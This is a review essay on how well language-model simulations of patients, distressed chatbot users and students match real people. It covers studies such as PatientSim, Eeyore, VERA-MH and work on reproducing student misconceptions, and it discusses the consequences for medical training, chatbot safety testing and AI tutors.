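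The participants were not ill themselves. Someone with real gallstones knows where it hurts without reading about it, but may be frightened and in a hurry, so real patients could do better or worse. The simulated users were also basic, built from one short prompt and a 2024 model. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a more careful method, in which the simulated user's first message reveals minimal, partial or full information, with the probability of each based on 10,965 real conversations about health. This could reproduce the first loss. To reproduce the second, developers would need to know which advice people believe and follow, and chat logs seldom record that.

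### Who judged PatientSim and Eeyore realistic

*PATIENTSIM* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator of emergency patients who vary in how they communicate. Each prompt combines facts from one of 170 hospital records with one of 37 personas. Thirty-six of the personas combine one of six personalities (including impatient, distrustful and overanxious), one of three levels of language ability, and either good or poor recall of medical history. The other is a highly confused patient. In one conversation, a distrustful patient complained that they had already mentioned feeling dizzy and suggested that the doctor take better notes.

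Four general practitioners held 108 conversations with the simulator and rated it 3.89 out of 4 on average. They had read each persona beforehand, so most of their ratings measure how well the simulator followed the persona. They also rated whether it communicated as they would expect a real emergency patient to, but nobody compared its replies with what real patients had said. About 39% of the simulator's informative sentences contained something that was not in the hospital record. The doctors found these additions plausible, but they may not have been true of the real patients.

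PatientSim was not fully realistic despite its rating of 3.89. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) reports that PatientSim's answers often contained enough detail for a diagnosis, and that clinicians found a vaguer version more realistic. Most of the models that Kyung and colleagues tried also had trouble expressing impatience and distrust, possibly because of their safety training.

*VeriSim* (2026) objects that PatientSim's records come from a database of mainly intensive-care patients, many of whom couldn't speak because they were sedated or on ventilators. The objection seems overstated, because Kyung and colleagues simulated emergency visits using emergency-department records, which include the patient's main complaint and pain score. But staff wrote those records, and their wording can be very different from the patient's.

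In *Eeyore*, Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) instead trained a simulator of depressed people on human conversations. They selected 3,042 conversations from Reddit, counselling videos and other sources, and had GPT-4o write a profile of each person's symptoms and habits of thought. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to produce that person's side of the conversation, then trained it to favour the better reply in each of a set of pairs. In 1,933 pairs, the worse reply was generated using a profile in which they had altered 30% of the details. In another 250, mental health professionals chose the reply that seemed closer to what a real depressed person with that profile would say.

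Fifteen counsellors and senior psychology students talked to Eeyore and to two simulators based on GPT-4o, a much larger model. They rated Eeyore higher on all five scales, which covered language, thought patterns, emotional expression, match with the profile and avoidance of AI-like replies, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. A model judge gave all three simulators similarly high scores, so the researchers concluded that automatic evaluation could not replace experts here.

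Eeyore is more likely than PatientSim to be realistic because it learned from people's own words. But the people in its data were not required to have a diagnosis of depression, and many were already seeking help. GPT-4o classed 1,945 of them as having low resistance to support and only 249 as having high resistance. The last stage of training also taught the model what professionals expect of depressed people, and the raters then judged it by similar expectations. If professionals share a mistaken view of depression, this procedure would reward the model for matching it.

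### Comparisons with what people say

Simulated patients can pass for real ones in short extracts. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) created 44 simulated patients with GPT-4o. Participants identified the simulated replies less often than they would have by guessing.

Differences are easier to find in whole conversations. *PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated depressed patients with people in part of Eeyore's data. People wrote 18 words per message on average, while the simulators averaged between 64 and 319. At every point in the first 16 messages, over 40% of the people were still going over their problems without much reflection. The simulated patients typically began to gain insight and become more positive around their third message. They also hardly ever gave a neutral or purely conversational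 reply, while 30–50% of people's messages at any point were neutral.

Professionals noticed such differences when they could compare two simulated patients. Hoang and colleagues showed 20 professionals pairs of patients at least four places apart in the benchmark's ranking, and the majority preferred the higher-ranked one in about 92% of cases. The professionals described the less realistic patients as too polished and self-aware. Expert judgment is therefore useful for choosing between simulators, but a high rating for one simulator doesn't establish that it is accurate.

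The human conversations used for comparison were acted or crowdsourced, because privacy rules make real therapy sessions hard to obtain. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) also compared simulated respiratory patients with actors, and found that the simulations reproduced the clinical content of the actors' answers fairly well but differed in conversational style and emotion.

### Patients with every symptom

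Questionnaires allow a comparison with much more data from real people. *The Average Patient* (2026) uses several, including the PHQ-9, which asks how often someone has had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The researchers had 17 models answer as patients with a stated severity, such as moderate depression, and compared them with real respondents who had the same total score. To measure variety, they took the average difference between two respondents with the same total:

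$$D = \mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^{9} |x_k - x'_k|$$

where $x_k$ and $x'_k$ are their answers about symptom $k$. An invented example shows how much a total can hide.

| | Answers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 18 |
| Second person | 0, 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 18 |
| Simulated patient | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 18 |

The two people differ by 18 points, while two copies of the simulated patient differ by 0. The models' actual answers varied a little, but at totals from 15 to 24 they varied 3.0 to 8.6 times less than people's. At least 99% of simulated patients reported all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts, compared with about half of real respondents.

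The models reproduced a stereotype of illness, in which a depressed patient has every listed depressive symptom to a moderate degree. They also left out symptoms that don't fit the stereotype. On a questionnaire about physical complaints, 76% of real respondents reported fainting spells, compared with 21% of simulated patients with the same total scores.

People pretending to be ill imitate patients better than the models do. In an earlier study, researchers told 39 uninjured students to feign the after-effects of an injury to get a reduction in tuition fees. These students answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same totals, while models playing an injured student did so at most 37% as often. The groups of students were small, but the result suggests that imitating a patient does not by itself explain the models' uniformity.

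The same pattern can invalidate a test of an AI interviewer. Simulated patients whose prompt gave only a severity had almost all of the eight symptoms, so an interviewer that always reported every symptom would have scored almost perfectly. When the researchers gave the simulator a real person's answers to put into words, 18.8% of the symptoms were absent. The AI interviewer then got 96–98% of symptoms right, compared with 81% for always reporting every symptom. Using real answers also restored half to two thirds of the variety. Adding a life story to the prompt or using a larger model helped much less.

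The interviewer's ratings of overall severity matched the prompt for only 20–26% of patients with a stated severity, compared with 42–61% of those with real answers. Much of the interviewer's apparent error came from the simulator. Models told they were mildly depressed had a median total score of 12, above the questionnaire's 5–9 range for mild depression. They may have treated "mild depression" as a diagnosis, which usually requires a score of at least 10, but they also scored too high when the prompt mentioned only a mild effect on daily life.

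Keough (2026), in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, also found that simulated patients were believable individually but not as a population. About 97% of those with elevated scores met a basic diagnostic rule for depression. But 18.2% of all simulated patients reached the threshold for treatment, compared with 7.5% of adults. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because the models were playing psychiatric patients rather than adults in general. It is harder to justify that a third of patients changed severity category when the same prompt was run twice.

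Such misrepresentation could harm patients who don't fit the usual description. A trainee who has met only simulated patients who have every symptom may be slow to recognise depression in someone who sleeps well. Software can have the same problem, and *The Average Patient* reports that a screening model trained on simulated patients was less accurate than one trained on real respondents.

### Distressed users in chatbot safety tests

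Developers also use simulated people in distress to check whether a chatbot notices a risk of suicide and directs the user to help, because putting real people at risk to find out would be unethical. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) examined one such test, VERA-MH, which varies the simulated user's level of risk and how openly the user talks about it. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations. Their safety ratings agreed well with one another (0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and with a model judge's (0.81). They gave mixed ratings on whether the users were realistic and showed the intended level of risk and openness.

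The test can therefore score conversations reliably even if they are unlike real ones. Suppose a chatbot recognises the risk in 98% of users who state it plainly and 60% of those who only hint at it. If 90% of simulated users state it plainly but only 40% of real users do, the chatbot will recognise the risk in about 94% of simulated users and 75% of real ones. The test would put the failure rate at about 6% instead of 25%, even though it scored every conversation correctly.

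Real users can be very indirect. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the researchers work. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user later wrote only in code, Ash's separate safety classifier did not flag the messages.

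Clinicians in the audit confirmed 80 conversations about suicide or self-harm that the classifier had missed, and the chatbot, Ash, had given crisis information in 77 of them. But a model judge had selected the conversations for review, and it could also have missed coded language. Clinicians therefore read a random sample of 600 conversations and found six with signs of risk. Ash had responded properly in all six. The paper estimates that Ash fails to respond properly to risk in at most 0.5% of conversations, but about 99% of conversations contained no risk. Because the sample included only six conversations with signs of risk, the failure rate among users at risk could still be as high as 46%.

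If a simulated user accepts advice too readily, for example by thanking the chatbot for a helpline number and promising to call, the test doesn't show how the chatbot responds when someone refuses. Simulated customers are often too cooperative in this way, and Hoang and colleagues' simulated depressed patients cheered up within a few messages.

*SAFE-Teen* (2026) deals with this by deliberately varying the user's response. For each scenario, clinicians chose what to vary: how much a simulated teenager revealed, whether the teenager accepted or declined help, or how the teenager reacted to a refusal. Automatic checks found the points in the conversation where the variation applied, such as an offer of help, and confirmed that the teenager had followed the assigned level of disclosure. Developers can therefore examine the chatbot's behaviour in each case without knowing how often real teenagers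 decline help, though they would still need real data to estimate how often the chatbot fails overall.

Other developers acknowledge that their simulated users are not calibrated to real ones. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) calls its simulated users approximations of clinical presentations. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) based 30 personas on 40 documented cases, but reports that the personas' messages were still stylised compared with real chat logs. Such tests are better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If a chatbot ignores a plain statement of suicidal intent, that is a serious problem even if the simulated user was unrealistic.

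### Learning from an inaccurate patient

Defenders of simulated patients can reply that practice doesn't require an exact copy of a patient. A student can learn to ask open questions by practising with an actor who has never had the illness. *EmoPatient* (2026) cites prospective and randomised studies in which practice with simulated patients improved clinical decision-making.

*Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie and Yang, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise with a simulated patient, with or without AI feedback on their technique. The group with feedback got better at asking questions and at reflecting back what the patient had said. The group without feedback did not improve, and its empathy declined. The trial did not compare simulated patients with actors, so it can't show whether a more realistic patient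 would have taught more.

In interviews, counsellors who had practised without feedback remained focused on offering solutions. One possible reason is that simulated patients respond well to this habit. A real person who gets advice too early may withdraw or argue, but the simulated patients that Hoang and colleagues studied quickly became positive and often proposed coping strategies themselves. Louie and Yang did not test this explanation. If it is right, a simulated patient with the wrong vocabulary or an unlikely set of symptoms can still be useful for training, as long as it responds badly to bad counselling.

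## Simulated students

Developers of AI tutors need to know which explanations help which students. Testing explanations on real students can take months, and a bad explanation may leave a child more confused than before. Developers therefore test tutors on simulated students, and some train tutors by rewarding them when a simulated student improves after an explanation. Exam designers have a similar problem, because they normally have to try a new question on many people to learn how hard it is.

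The main difficulty is that the model can usually answer correctly but has to fail in the way a particular learner would. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "epistemic boundary" for the limit of what a learner can know at a given moment. A simulator has to stay within this boundary and reproduce the learner's misconceptions.

### Error rates and error patterns

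Suppose a student adds fractions by adding the numerators and then the denominators, and so gets 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3. The student multiplies fractions correctly, because the right method there is to multiply the numerators and the denominators. The table compares this student with an invented simulator.

| Question | Correct answer | Student | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 + 1/3 | 5/6 | 2/5 | 5/6 |
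| 1/4 + 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/6 | 3/4 |
| 2/3 + 1/5 | 13/15 | 3/8 | 14/15 |
| 1/2 × 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| 2/3 × 1/5 | 2/15 | 2/15 | 2/15 |
| 3/4 × 1/2 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 5/8 |

The student and the simulator both get three questions wrong. A tutor can work out the student's rule from the wrong answers, and might ask how adding something to 1/2 can give 2/5, which is less than 1/2. No misconception explains the simulator's errors, so the best a tutor can do is suggest checking the working. Real students make slips too, but a tutor trained on this simulator would learn to treat every error as a slip.

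He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024) used real data in *Psychometric Alignment* to show how misleading scores can be. They took the answers of 150 students, mostly aged 11 or 12, to 50 maths questions, and shuffled each student's right and wrong answers among the questions. Every student kept the same score, but the questions' difficulty in the shuffled data was almost unrelated to their real difficulty (a correlation of 0.07).

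They therefore proposed comparing which questions are hard for people and for models. In the standard model they used, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the student's ability and $b$ the question's difficulty. A student whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Psychometric alignment is the correlation between the difficulties estimated from people's answers and those estimated from simulated answers.

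| Subject and learners | Two groups of people | Best persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, mostly ages 11–12 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| First words, ages 16–30 months | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Spanish vocabulary, English-speaking app users | 0.74 | 0.43 |

Larger models often did worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 reached only 0.20 in maths. Fine-tuning on other learners' answers beat the best prompt only for toddlers' vocabulary. All of these models are now old. The measure also doesn't distinguish between wrong answers, so a simulator could score perfectly even if it answered 3/7 whenever a child would answer 2/5.

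### Does a "weak student" prompt remove knowledge?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave 21 models questions from US medical licensing exams, Cambridge English reading tests and the SAT, a US college admission test. Telling a model to answer as a weak student typically changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. GPT-5 got 92.4% of the SAT maths questions right without the prompt and 91.4% with it. The prompts deliberately said little about what a weak student is like.

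More detailed prompts have larger but erratic effects. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) prompted OpenAI's o1 to play a middle-school student who makes careless errors, counts on fingers and gives up easily. The model still solved 99% of 100 word problems, although its reasoning sounded clearly different from when it played a strong student.

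Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 74% with the same description. Accuracy was 93% when the prompt also included an example of a weak student's answer, and 27% when the model revised its first answer to fit the persona better. Some models can give wrong answers on request, but how often they do so depends on the prompting method, not on any real student's ability. The researchers did not compare the models' errors with real students' errors.

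Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, compared 11 models with real students on 489 questions from a US national assessment. They asked the models to answer as an average student in grade 4, 8 or 12 (roughly ages 9, 13 and 17). No combination of model and prompt matched the average student in both maths and reading at all three grades. Some weaker models came fairly close in maths without being told to answer as a student, but only because they were bad at maths.

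### Reproducing a particular mistake

A prompt can also name the misconception the model should imitate. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) tested this with 1,857 multiple-choice maths questions for school pupils, in which many wrong options came with a description of the misconception behind them. GPT-4.1 answered 92.4% of the questions correctly, but when given a misconception, it picked the matching wrong option only 66.3% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B did so 40.8% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from choosing among the three wrong options at random.

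Ross and Andreas then trained Llama on errors it had generated. The model first generates a wrong answer, for instance that the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10 is 17. Next, it infers a misconception that would explain the answer, such as that the range is the largest number. Finally, it answers the question as a student with that misconception. If it gets 17 again, the misconception probably explains the error, and the example gets more weight in training. The best version of this method raised accuracy to 44.4%.

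The method doesn't need examples of real students' errors, which are scarce. But educators wrote the wrong options and the descriptions, so the test measures agreement with experts about which answer a misconception leads to. It doesn't measure how often students hold the misconception or how consistently they apply it. A wrong answer can also have several causes. For example, someone could answer 17 because they forgot to subtract the smallest number. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) argues for checking whether simulated reasoning fits what the student did, as well as whether it sounds like a student.

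Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, compared simulators with real middle-school students in online maths chats with human tutors. Each simulator wrote the student's next message, given the conversation so far. The simulator in the last column had an unfair advantage because its prompt included a summary of the student's behaviour in that same conversation.

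| | Prompted GPT-4.1 | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4.1 with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of message as the student | 50% | 68% | 51% |
| Right or wrong when the student was | 59% | 58% | 68% |
| Same error when the student was wrong | 2% | 5% | 19% |
| Overlap in wording (0–1) | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

The fine-tuned model, which was trained further to score well on such measures, was much better at writing like a student. When a tutor asked if a student was ready to enter an answer, the student wrote "yes", a version with fine-tuning alone wrote "yes thank you", and a prompted model wrote a full sentence with a dash. But the fine-tuned model made the student's error only about one time in twenty. Some of this failure was unavoidable because the simulators were given none of the student's earlier work and so had little evidence of their misconceptions. Scarlatos and colleagues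 also had no estimate of how well a person could score on these measures.

Learners' earlier work does help models imitate them, though how much depends on the subject. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on many learners' records, then trained a separate copy on the records of each of 60 individuals. In chess, these copies predicted 51% of a player's moves, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 with the player's history in its prompt and 45% for a chess model that knew only the player's rating. In maths, they predicted which of four options a student chose 64% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4. The maths comparison covers only 15 students, and the difference may be due to chance. The maths score also includes questions the student got right, so it doesn't show how well the copies reproduced mistakes.

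### Students who understand every hint

A tutor also needs students who respond realistically to help. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, gave simulated students three kinds of feedback on a wrong answer. For a student who adds numerators and denominators, targeted feedback would explain that the fractions need a common denominator. Misaligned feedback would address a different misconception, and generic feedback would say only that the answer is wrong. Their score is

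$$F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

where the three terms are the shares of students who switch to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A score near 0 means that the content of the feedback hardly matters. The table shows two of the seven models on arithmetic problems.

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
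| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The simulators had the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, which makes the test harder. However, when Do and colleagues had models explain their wrong answer before the feedback, several gave coherent reasoning that fitted the misconception. As soon as the feedback arrived, they dropped that reasoning and solved the problem again with their own knowledge.

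This could easily produce a bad tutor. With GPT-OSS-120B as the student, a tutor that only says "that's not correct" succeeds 93% of the time, so it gains almost nothing by working out what the student misunderstands. A child who believes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 may not know what to change when told only that this is wrong. The developer would have to test the tutor on real students to discover the problem, as with assistants that improve only in conversations with simulated users.

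Do and colleagues improved the simulators by fine-tuning them on synthetic examples in which students corrected themselves only after targeted feedback. The fine-tuning raised one small model's score on the arithmetic problems by 0.56. But a perfect score of 1 would be unrealistic, because real students sometimes find their mistake when told only that an answer is wrong, and sometimes don't understand a good explanation. The researchers did not measure how real students would score.

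StudentSim has a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues scored the simulators on how well they predicted students' own answers, and also on how often they reached the correct answer after a hint. The maths simulators did so 92% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4. Yang and colleagues rightly argue that a tutor can't learn from a student who ignores guidance, but this score treats every failure to understand a hint as a fault in the simulator. In chess and maths, a language model wrote the hints and the real students never saw them, so nobody knows how many would have understood them.

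Yang and colleagues also trained chess tutors against simulated students and had eight competitive players rate the tutors' advice.

| Tutor | Free of misleading errors | Quality of guidance (1–5) | Personalisation (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training against a student | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained against GPT-5.4 | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| Trained against StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

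The comparison favours StudentSim, but the reward used to train its tutor also included a penalty for misdescribing the board and a score for following the intended teaching style. These probably explain much of the improvement in accuracy and personalisation. The players judged the advice as experts, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone learned more chess from it.

### Learning at a human pace

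A simulator could make realistic mistakes today and still learn too fast. People's error rates typically fall quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly following the power law of practice:

$$E(n) = A\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E(n)$ is the error rate at the $n$th attempt, $A$ is the initial error rate and $\alpha$ is the speed of learning. With $A$ = 60% and $\alpha$ = 0.5, the error rate falls to 30% by the fourth attempt and 6% by the hundredth. *CogEvolution* (2026) fitted such curves to simulated students over 100 practice opportunities and reported a close match to the human pattern.

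A matching curve is weak evidence that the simulator learns as people do, because averages can match even when individuals differ, as in the cooperation experiment. A student who comes to understand common denominators may go from getting every fraction addition wrong to getting nearly all right. If students reach this point at different times, their average curve could look the same as that of a simulator that makes random slips less and less often.

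In *TutorGym* (2025), the error rates of model-based students looked much like those of people across 30 computer tutoring systems. But the models already knew the maths, so the paper suggests that the examples in the prompt may mostly have taught them where and in what order to enter answers.

### Caricatures of weaker students and second-language learners

Some persona prompts encourage a model to guess ability from social background. He-Yueya and colleagues used maths personas that stated a child's age and gender and whether the child received free school meals because of poverty. The prompt then asked whether a child with these characteristics could solve the problem. A model that answers from a stereotype will make simulated poor children fail questions that many real ones can solve. Mentioning race can also distort results. When Senthil Kumar and colleagues added a racial background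 to the persona, the accuracy gap between strong and weak students shrank further.

*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) cites interviews in which teachers who had tutored simulated students found their language uniformly too complex and their emotional responses lacking. Fine-tuning corrects the complexity but not the uniformity. Scarlatos and colleagues found that real students could be terse, talkative or persistently helpless, while simulated ones all responded in much the same way. Synthetic surveys flatten social groups similarly.

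Including a second-language learner's history in the prompt may do little to make a simulation of that learner more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared the rate and types of errors in simulated English essays with those of 15 real learners. GPT-5.4 scored 0.514 and a small model with no special training scored 0.513, while StudentSim scored 0.562.

Simulators that caricature students can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a student is good at maths but misreads "fewer than" in an English word problem. If a simulator treats weak English as weak maths, a school may give the student easier sums when clearer wording would have helped. Test designers can find questions with confusing wording by checking whether they are harder for language learners than for native speakers of the same maths ability, but this requires answers from real students in both groups.

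### Question design and teacher practice

Question designers can benefit from much less accurate simulations, because they mainly need to know which questions are harder. Li and colleagues had models estimate difficulty without a persona and then as a weak, average and strong student, and averaged the four estimates. The models' average correlation with real difficulty rose from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's rose from 0.34 to 0.47. The researchers attribute this to averaging out noise, not to successful imitation. The averaged estimates could still help a designer choose which questions to try out first. In the toddler vocabulary test, the best fine-tuned model was as informative about difficulty as data from 10–20 real children.

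Models can also suggest the incorrect options for multiple-choice questions. With Ross and Andreas's consistency check, 49% of GPT-4.1's suggestions matched an option written by an expert, compared with 45% without it. The remaining suggestions do little harm if a teacher reviews them before students see the question.

*Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (2025), a review of the field, reports that simulated students let new teachers practise without exposing real pupils to beginners' mistakes. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes one such system, TutorUp, in which novice educators practise keeping simulated students engaged. A convincing manner may be enough for this purpose, since the teacher is responding to boredom or reluctance.

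To practise diagnosing errors, teachers need a student who keeps making the same mistake until they find its cause. One option is to have a conventional program determine the answers and a language model only phrase them. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* describes MalruleLib, a library that stores known misconceptions as programs. A program that adds numerators and denominators would give 2/5 for 1/2 + 1/3 every time, even if the language model can add fractions correctly.
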